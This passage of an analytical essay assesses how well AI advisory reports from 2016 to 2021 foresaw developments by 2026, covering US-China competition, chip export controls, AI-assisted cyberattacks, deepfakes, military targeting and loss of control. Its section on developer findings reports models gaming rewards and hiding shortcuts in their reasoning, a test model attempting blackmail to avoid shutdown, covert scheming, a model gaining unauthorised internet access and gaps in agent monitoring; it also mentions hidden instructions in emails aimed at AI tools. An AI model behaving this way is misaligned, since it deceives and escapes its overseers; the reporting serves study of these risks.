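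The comparison is most lopsided when measured in money. According to Lynch, private investment in AI in 2025 was 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure understates what the country spends, because the government also invests in companies through guidance funds, which are state funds that pursue both profit and the government's goals. These funds invested an estimated 912 billion dollars between 2000 and 2023, in AI and many other industries.

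That is about 38 billion dollars in an average year. If a third of it went to AI, the Chinese total would double, but China would still be far behind. But the private figures also put China below Europe, which attracted 20.9 billion dollars, and no European model competes with Kimi K3 at the frontier. The figures probably miss a great deal of Chinese money, and Chinese laboratories probably also get much more out of each dollar.

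China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, so it has more influence abroad than rankings of the best models suggest. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese ones, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that giving models away also strengthens China's industrial dominance.

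Whether the NSCAI's warning was right depends on what "the world's leader in AI" means. Chan, in written testimony to a House committee on competition with China, said that the Chinese government is not trying to build general AI. She said it wants to use AI widely in factories, hospitals and public services, and that the 2017 plan was part of that effort. By that standard, a lag of several months in the best model matters little. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, accepts the standard but doubts that China meets it, because Chinese firms were slow to adopt earlier information technologies and there are too few skilled workers. On research, China leads in the volume of publications and patents, while the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The NSCAI declined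 to keep a scorecard, so its readers had to choose among these measures themselves.

### Data and talent, or chips and money?

The NSCAI named computing power but seldom put it first. In NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the chairmen wrote that countries and companies would compete in "computing, data, and talent". Five months later, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* described AI as a stack of elements and called talent "the most essential requirement", followed in order by data, hardware and algorithms. CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* lists three building blocks, which are hardware, data and algorithms. Neither NSCAI's stack nor CSET's list includes electricity or capital.

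The House of Lords committee focused more on data than on chips when it considered the power of companies. It asked the government and the competition regulator to review whether large technology firms were monopolising data.

By 2026 the scarce inputs were chips, electricity and the money to buy them. The AI Index puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, which Lynch compares with the peak demand of New York State. The International Energy Agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were holding back construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

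The commissioners deserve credit for recognizing the importance of chips. Schmidt and Work wrote that "Microelectronics power all AI" and warned that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the most advanced chips. In 2017, the Chinese government had listed high-end chips among the things its AI industry lacked. Both saw the bottleneck, but they thought mainly about who could make chips and much less about who could afford to buy hundreds of thousands of them.

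The commission's warning may yet come true because of energy, a reason the commission did not give. The Next Web lists energy infrastructure among the areas where China leads. If electricity becomes harder to get than chips, the country that builds power stations and grid lines fastest will have the advantage.

The commissioners wanted the United States to improve science teaching and make immigration easier for skilled people. But in 2026, Lynch reports, the number of AI scholars moving to the country was 89 per cent lower than in 2017, with a fall of 80 per cent in the last year alone. American models have kept their lead, but that is weak evidence that the commissioners overrated talent, because a shortage of newcomers would take years to have a visible effect. A researcher who arrived in 2017 may still be working in California, and when the commission reported, between 85 and 90 per cent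 of Chinese doctoral graduates were staying in the country after their degrees.

### What became of the commission's advice?

The commissioners made four recommendations about computing power that can be traced to what governments did.

| The NSCAI's advice in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Spend about 35 billion dollars on bringing advanced chip-making back to America | Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, with 39 billion dollars of incentives |
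| Persuade the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China both kinds of advanced lithography machine | The Dutch refused the most advanced kind and went on selling much of the other |
| Restrict sales of AI chips only to prevent human rights violations | In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned sales of the best AI chips to China altogether |
| Build a national computing resource for researchers | A small version opened in 2024 |

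Congress did roughly what the National Security Commission on AI wanted on chip factories. The commission had asked for at least 15 billion dollars in subsidies and a 40 per cent tax credit, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*. The National Academies call the resulting programme "a once-in-a-generation effort".

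Export controls cover some of the machines that make chips by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The previous generation, ArF immersion, projects deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. By using repeated exposures, which take longer, a factory can make chips with these older machines that are much more advanced than the machines were designed for.

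NSCAI's *Technology Protection* recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for both generations, meaning officials would refuse a licence unless there was a special reason to grant it. This was a sensible place to apply pressure, because CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* had found that the United States and its allies led at nearly every step of making advanced chips, and that Chinese factories were several generations behind.

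Governments adopted only part of the idea. The Netherlands has kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China, but toolmakers have continued to supply "vast quantities" of other very capable equipment, including ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

On chips, the government went much further than the commission, which had proposed only that American firms not supply AI chips for uses that violate human rights. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped sales to China of many chip-making tools and of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the chips that companies were using to train leading models. It also forbade Americans to support advanced chip production there. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* describes these rules as the most comprehensive technology export controls in a generation.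 The department extended them in October 2023. In December 2024 it added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers and put limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*).

The commission identified the right industry but the wrong product. It treated AI chips as ordinary commercial goods that some customers might misuse. Nineteen months later, the government treated the same chips as the product to keep from China.

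The national computing resource got the least. The commissioners proposed a pilot in 2020, and in NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* they asked for a permanent network that would give university researchers chips, data and places to test their systems. Congress ordered a task force to plan one, and the task force requested 2.6 billion dollars over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). Amazon alone plans to spend more than that on its facilities in five days of 2026. The National AI Research Resource opened in 2024 as a partnership with companies. Academics who have any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands, the Atlantic Council reports. In a later submission, Stanford HAI and two other Stanford centres still asked the government to "establish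 and fund" the resource.

### Did the warning prevent what it predicted?

A defender of the commission could argue that China has not taken the lead because the trends changed, as the commission had urged. That holds only if somebody acted on the warning and made a difference.

Congress acted on chip factories, but the commission was only one of many voices urging it to. A presidential panel of scientists recommended in January 2017 that the country defend its chip industry against China, according to Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017). A chip shortage also shut down car production just as the commission was finishing its work. Schmidt and Work mention one American carmaker that lost an estimated 2.5 billion dollars. The commission probably helped pass the law, since its staff wrote draft legislation, but a similar law may well have passed anyway.

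New factories also take years to build, so the subsidies cannot explain the American lead of 2023 or 2024. Export controls could explain it because they took effect at once, but the evidence is poor. Epoch's comparison of the two countries begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot show whether the gap was smaller before them.

Specialists disagree about the longer-term effect of the export controls. Reinsch et al. (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that the controls on tools give China a reason to develop its own and to buy from third countries, which eventually weakens American companies. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, a Washington think tank, replies that China set out to end its dependence on foreign tools long before the controls. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government that already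 wanted to be self-sufficient can still speed up when it loses its supplies. In December 2025, China was preparing up to $70 billion in new incentives for its chip industry, according to a Bloomberg report that Oxman (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. That is nearly twice what the CHIPS Act provided, although nobody can tell how much of it Beijing would have spent without the controls.

The largest change in trend came when American companies began to spend on AI at a rate that no NSCAI commissioner had proposed for the government or predicted for business. The NSCAI's advice had little to do with that, since the companies were responding to ChatGPT and to one another. Its warning may have made the American position somewhat safer, but it did not create the lead.

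### A few companies

Schmidt and Work worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs, because cutting-edge work needed more and more computing power and data. This was a good forecast. It matches the fifth item on the 2026 AI100 list, that a small number of American and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced AI, so it counts toward the NSCAI's recall.

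Its chapter on innovation describes American AI development as concentrating in fewer organisations, fewer regions and fewer lines of research. Between 2004 and 2018, 131 AI professors left universities for industry. Large technology companies bought 90 per cent of Silicon Valley's AI start-ups between 2013 and 2018. The commissioners expected start-ups to have "narrowing paths to growth" because advanced models were expensive and large companies were likely to buy promising rivals.

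The commissioners were right about cost and partly wrong about start-ups. Two of the three companies with the strongest public models in December 2026 were OpenAI, which was a young firm in 2021, and Anthropic, which was founded that year. Both grew enormously without a larger company buying them, but they relied on large companies for computing power, so the commissioners' underlying point about dependence has held up. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* lists computing power, data, models and the channels for reaching customers as areas where established companies can put pressure on newcomers.

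Several commissioners had a stake in this subject, including the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. Two members abstained on the chapter because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The chapter's main remedy for concentration was public money for research, which would have bought a good deal of cloud computing from these same firms. The firms' interests may help explain why the remedy included little about competition law. They don't make the chapter's diagnosis wrong, and the diagnosis was unflattering to the companies.

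The commissioners judged the scale of spending better than who would pay for it. They wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year, from just under 1 billion dollars in 2020 to 32 billion in fiscal year 2026. They also envisaged "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years", but the hundreds of billions came from shareholders and lenders instead. For 2026, Amazon plans about 220 billion dollars of capital spending, Alphabet up to 205 billion, Microsoft about 170 billion and Meta up to 145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Together that is up to 740 billion, 23 times the research budget the commission wanted for the same year. The four companies spent about 410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

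By late October 2026, these four and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in. None of the convenings foresaw a building boom on this scale, so they all missed the fourth item on the AI100 list, infrastructure and its costs.

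The companies at the frontier have also become more secretive. According to Fudan University, 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to check or repeat the work. Open-weight models loosen the companies' hold somewhat, but universities may lack the hardware to run them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Just loading the model would take 35 Nvidia H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and a typical academic researcher has eight at most.

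## Which dangers did they warn of, and which came?

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues wrote that it would be hard to stop a dangerous AI algorithm from spreading, because other people reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. Criminals, like anyone else, can download open-weight models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It blamed widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's model without permission (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

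Besides deliberate misuse, advisers of the period argued about weapons of war and whether people might lose control of AI. How accurately they anticipated events varied by subject.

### Misuse

Brundage and colleagues warned that AI would let attackers send tailored phishing emails in bulk. A crude email sent to a million people fools very few of them. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one victim and poses as a friend or colleague, works much better but takes skilled labour. Software that does the research and the writing removes most of that work. Brundage and colleagues expected the same effect wherever skilled labour limited an attack, and they expected attackers to strike more often and go after targets that had not been worth the effort before.

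They also expected that, without adequate defences, new kinds of attack would appear, including attacks on AI systems themselves, and that attacks would become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrated its argument with scenarios in digital, physical and political security, some of them written as short stories. It did not present these as definitive forecasts, and said that some might not be technically possible within five years. Most are therefore too vague to judge as forecasts, but one can still check whether the events they describe had happened by February 2023, when the five years ended, and by December 2026.

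| Scenario | By February 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software writes tailored phishing messages | Mostly in research | Yes |
| Software finds weaknesses and breaks in | Mostly in research and contests | Yes |
| Convincing fake video and voices | Yes, but often crude | Yes |
| AI-driven influence campaigns | Simple bots | Partly |
| Terrorists use drones and robots that guide themselves | No | Mostly armies, not terrorists |

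*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, described threats it considered plausible within five years. In one of its scenarios, a woman who manages a security robot opens a brochure for a model train set. An AI system had worked out from her online profile that she would want it, and a freelance hacker had hidden malicious software inside. This was already plausible, since researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click on the links. ChatGPT had been public for only three months when the five years ended. In a 2024 study of 101 volunteers, Heiding and colleagues tested language models that researched their targets and wrote to them without human help. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that 54 per cent of recipients clicked,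 the same share as for messages by human experts, against 12 per cent for generic messages.

Brundage and colleagues were more cautious about hacking. In a 2016 contest run by the US military's research agency, programs attacked one another's systems, and the winner then did badly against human experts. The team knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, but expected one soon. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected one within a year. The team thought hacking tools might eventually outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time".

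The first campaign in which AI did most of the work came to light in September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state targeted about thirty organisations using Claude, which did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group got into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes reported findings that were not real. The campaign came to light more than two and a half years after the five-year period ended. Fye and colleagues allow a margin of 30 per cent of a forecast's length, which would have extended the period only to August 2024.

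### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, attacks of this kind were common enough to prompt general warnings. On 5 December 2026 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI, because a presidential order tells federal agencies to use that term. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that another American agency, which protects government networks and critical infrastructure, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

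Figures from Japan suggest how steep the rise was. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count does not show how many.

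Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that attacks had been rising since September. Victims take time to notice and report attacks, so the autumn count is probably still incomplete.

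The scenario closest to these events involves fictional ransomware called WannaLaugh. In it, new ways of finding software flaws first make large companies and some Western governments safer. After a year or two, criminal gangs adopt these methods, infect hundreds of millions of neglected phones, laptops and household gadgets, and force tens of millions of people to pay 300 euros each. Nothing on that scale has happened, but the gap between well-maintained and neglected systems has appeared. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the danger comes from weaknesses that organisations "tolerated for far too long".

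The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. Brundage and colleagues had predicted much the same expansion of existing threats, which came later than they expected.

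The prediction of attacks on AI systems was also right in general. The main example was a stop sign with a few altered pixels that a self-driving car would misread, while the FBI's concern in 2026 was office software. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or invoice that a company's AI tool will read, so the FBI advised that no such tool should be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

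The prediction that attacks would be harder to trace has only partly come true. The NCSC found AI-driven attacks "noisy" and easy to detect, at least for now. But detecting an attack is easier than identifying the attacker, and the FBI announced no arrests and named no culprits.

Brundage and colleagues also recommended red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find the flaws before an enemy does. They recognised that programs which look for flaws help both attackers and defenders, and left open which side would benefit more in the long run. Much of the software that attackers used in 2026 began as red-teaming tools. David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. More than a hundred signatories of an open letter also warned of a "limited window" to prepare (CBS News, *OpenAI,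 Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026).

### Faked recordings and influence campaigns

Brundage and colleagues' best prediction was about recordings. In 2018 a video was usually enough to settle what had happened, because convincing forgeries were still hard to make. They thought good forgeries might end this, which would make it easier for guilty people to dismiss real evidence as fake. They also imagined that a chatbot might one day pose as someone else on a video call.

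A fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender appeared in March 2022, within the five years that Brundage and colleagues' forecast covered, but it was clumsy and fooled few people. By early 2024 forgeries had improved. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million dollars after a video call in which all the other participants were faked colleagues. The eighth item on the 2026 AI100 list is that people can no longer assume recordings are trustworthy, and Brundage and colleagues deserve credit for warning of this.

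*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) deserves less credit for its warnings about propaganda. It described campaigns that would send each voter in a swing district a personal message, and bots that would bury true information under floods of text. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026).

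The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media, the part of the operation closest to the 2018 scenario, seem to have attracted little attention. In both cases AI let the operators use old methods with less work. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so it could have missed a campaign that ran on an open-weight model.

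Chatbots also gave wrong answers about voting without anyone intending it. In a test of seven chatbots for a nonprofit, 14 per cent of the answers given in October 2026 on how and where to vote were wrong or out of date, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). Before that November's American midterms, 21 per cent of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot question, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). Brundage and colleagues had left accidents out of their study, so it did not cover such errors.

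### Drones

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let one person launch many drones at once. At the time, Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones, but with human pilots. In the paper's fictional scenario of a physical attack, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins the other robots in a Berlin ministry and does the same chores as them until it recognises the finance minister and the bomb explodes.

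They also noted that a self-steering drone does not need a radio link, so it can operate where an enemy is jamming signals. This has mattered most in Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's drones. A Ukrainian pilot can choose a target and let software steer the last stretch. Bondar (2025) reports in the CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The earlier authors were right about the technical advantage but had worried mostly about small groups and individuals.

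### War

Stanford's 2016 AI100 panel left out military uses, though the preface to its report mentions the need to watch for "potentially destabilizing developments" in defence. The panel therefore gets no credit for anticipating the seventh item on the 2026 list, that AI has become a transformative force in real wars.

Others who discussed war concentrated on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. In July 2015, six months after the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Under the Asilomar principles of 2017, states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018 the House of Lords committee complained that Britain was out of step with other governments because the Ministry of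 Defence counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand its commander's broader intent.

Governments were discussing a ban on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Brundage and colleagues thought a strong ban was unlikely in the near term because important states opposed it. They were right, as none was adopted in the following five years.

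Meanwhile, armies were adopting AI that recommends targets to people. In April 2017, two months after the Oxford workshop, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use software to pick out objects in drone video. Palantir, an American company, now supplies a Maven system that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. A person approves each strike, so the system is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

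Human approval of strikes is a weaker safeguard when people have little time to check each target. Six Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* (Abraham, 2024, *'Lavender'*) that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check each target independently.

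The same question arose on a larger scale in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Many officers work in parallel, so each target may have received far more than 86 seconds of attention, but the staff still had to check more than 1,000 targets in a day.

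One American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Oxford report in 2018 and is now Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

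The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so AI's part in the deaths remains unknown. Outdated intelligence can mislead an officer with or without AI, but software could have made the error more likely by presenting an old record as a current target or by producing so many targets that nobody had time to recheck them. Investigators would need records of what the system displayed and what the officers checked to decide between these explanations.

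The subjects that the advisers had chosen did not cover a strike like this one. Nobody has claimed that the officers meant to hit a school, so it was not malicious use as the Oxford report defined it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied either, because a person gave the final approval. Brundage and colleagues named a related danger, that conflicts could escalate out of control as weapons act ever faster, but put it outside their scope.

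The NSCAI came closest to describing how armies now use AI. In 2021 its commissioners wanted the American armed forces to be ready by 2025 to use AI throughout their work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, and expected AI to speed up decisions in war. They earn credit for the seventh item. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that commanders could use such weapons lawfully if they were properly tested and a human had authorised their use.

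### Losing control of AI

The 2016 AI100 panel dealt with loss of control in a few sentences. It "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and the panel thought nobody was likely to soon. It worried more about fear of AI, which it said would lead to missteps that slowed the technology or drove it underground, holding back work on safety.

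The Future of Life Institute held its two conferences out of the opposite worry, that people might start safety work too late. The organisers announced the Puerto Rico meeting only after it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Nick Bostrom spoke about research on the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that Michael Osborne presented his estimates of the jobs at risk from automation.

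Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most AI researchers at the meeting guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Like the AI100 panel, they did not think the danger was imminent, but they disagreed with the panel about what to do. Safety research may take decades, so it has to start long before human-level AI arrives. The National Academies made a similar argument about replacing ciphers.

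The meeting led to a letter and to research funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, helped pay for the conference (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). AAAS's *The Future of AI* (2016) reports that Elon Musk, who attended, then gave 10 million dollars for research, which the institute distributed. The projects covered economics, ethics and the safety of AI systems.

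At Asilomar in January 2017, the attendees agreed to avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. They also adopted several principles about control, which the Future of Life Institute published. Under these principles, people should choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI. Developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values for as long as they run, and should put "strict safety and control measures" on any system that can improve or copy itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth.

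Another principle is that the effort put into planning for catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a billion people has an expected toll of ten million deaths, so by this principle even someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely should put a good deal of effort into preventing it. The AI100 panel's sentence about an imminent threat leaves out the size of the harm.

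The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* lists about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,300 other people as signatories. In September 2025 the institute went beyond voluntary principles and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has more than 106,000 signatories.

### What developers have found

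The clearest evidence so far concerns reward gaming. If a model finds a shortcut during reinforcement learning that earns a high reward without doing the task, training strengthens the shortcut. Developers can often spot this by reading the model's written reasoning, where it may discuss the shortcut openly.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty had made the reasoning look better but less informative to the developers. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

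Deception has appeared mostly in tests that researchers designed to provoke it. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several developers control of an invented company's email and let them discover that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and had seen no such behaviour in real use. The test shows that a model can resort to blackmail under that pressure, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

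Training can reduce such behaviour. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested models for covert actions, such as withholding task-relevant information. After OpenAI's o3 model was trained on rules against scheming, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. More recently, Google found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

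Developers have also had lapses in control over their own models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

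Outsiders had found gaps in supervision at OpenAI as well. Two researchers, from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

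These events count against the AI100 panel's warning about fear. OpenAI slowed down for eleven days because it was worried, and its safety measures became stricter afterwards. A pause imposed from outside on the whole industry might have had other effects, so this one case doesn't refute the warning. The events also show that the Asilomar principle on control measures addressed a practical need, since a leading company was still adding basic ones nearly ten years after the conference.

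### Who still thinks the risk is small?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes one of the best-known sceptical arguments. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that organisations test a system on work where mistakes do little harm before giving it control of anything important, and that a system that misreads its instructions disastrously would fail those tests. They treat deception by AI as a serious engineering problem that developers can work on with ordinary methods.

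The record of 2025 and 2026 partly supports them. Developers found most of these faults themselves, in tests or during training, and greatly reduced some of them. But early trials give useful evidence only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes are high. A model that can tell a test from real work might pass every trial and still behave differently later. The OpenAI and Apollo finding weakens the argument from early trials, though it does not show that any model has deliberately behaved one way in trials and another way later.

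Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Reward gaming is well documented, but a resulting takeover is a prediction. Cheating on a coding exercise does not show that a model would seek power or could keep it.

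Nobody knows yet whether these habits will grow more dangerous as models become more capable, or whether developers' monitoring will keep up. There are no past takeovers from which to calculate a probability, so experts' estimates depend on how much weight they give to laboratory findings and to arguments about future systems.

The AI100 panel was right that AI was not an imminent threat in 2016, but a forecaster who assumed no change would have said the same. Its statement about machines with "self-sustaining" long-term goals and "intent" is too vague to score. The agents of 2026 pursue goals through many steps, sometimes doing the equivalent of a day or more of skilled work, but users usually set those goals, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such agents fit the panel's description.

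The tenth item on the 2026 AI100 list is that risks which once looked like science fiction are emerging. The Asilomar attendees deserve credit for naming the control of self-improving systems as a subject that needed strict measures, though they did not say when the need would arise. Christiano's three years end in November 2029, shortly before the end of the period the 2016 panel covered. A takeover by then would show that the panel's reassurance was badly mistaken, but the absence of one would not show that Christiano was wrong, because he called the risk high without giving a probability.

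## Did the rules they proposed fit the AI that arrived?

The Asilomar attendees asked for strict control measures but did not say who should enforce them. Panels that advised governments had to answer that question, and most opposed a law on AI as such. They wanted the regulators of cars, medical devices, banks and so on to deal with AI in their own fields, with a set of general principles to guide everyone. That arrangement suits AI that does one job in one industry but is awkward for a model that does thousands of jobs in every industry.

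### No law for AI as such

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wanted officials to first check whether existing rules already covered a risk or needed adapting. Its main example was transport. Aviation regulators had just allowed drones under 55 pounds to fly for work in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. They planned to relax the limits as evidence of safe flying built up. This method works when regulators know what a machine is for and can measure how safely it does that job. American roads had about one death per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car had to match that figure. Nobody has a comparable figure for a chatbot, because people use it for tasks as different as tax returns and chemistry questions.

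Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) argued against regulating AI in general because nobody could define it clearly and its risks differed from field to field. The panel still wanted rules, and it relied on a study of privacy law in four European countries and the United States. Deirdre Mulligan, a co-author of that study, sat on AI100's standing committee. According to the study, companies in Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, treated privacy as a matter of avoiding fines. Companies in Germany and the United States faced vaguer goals, tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and they took more responsibility for protecting people's data. The panel hoped AI regulators would copy the German and American approach.

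The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, called the abilities of AI "narrow and specific", and the committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, thought it too soon for sector-wide rules, UKTN (2016) reported. In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence heard from some witnesses who thought existing law was enough, some who wanted immediate action, and some who wanted to go slowly, but few could say what specific rules they had in mind. One warned that if Parliament regulated only "AI" software, companies would stop calling their software AI. Michael Wooldridge also advised against a law specific to AI.

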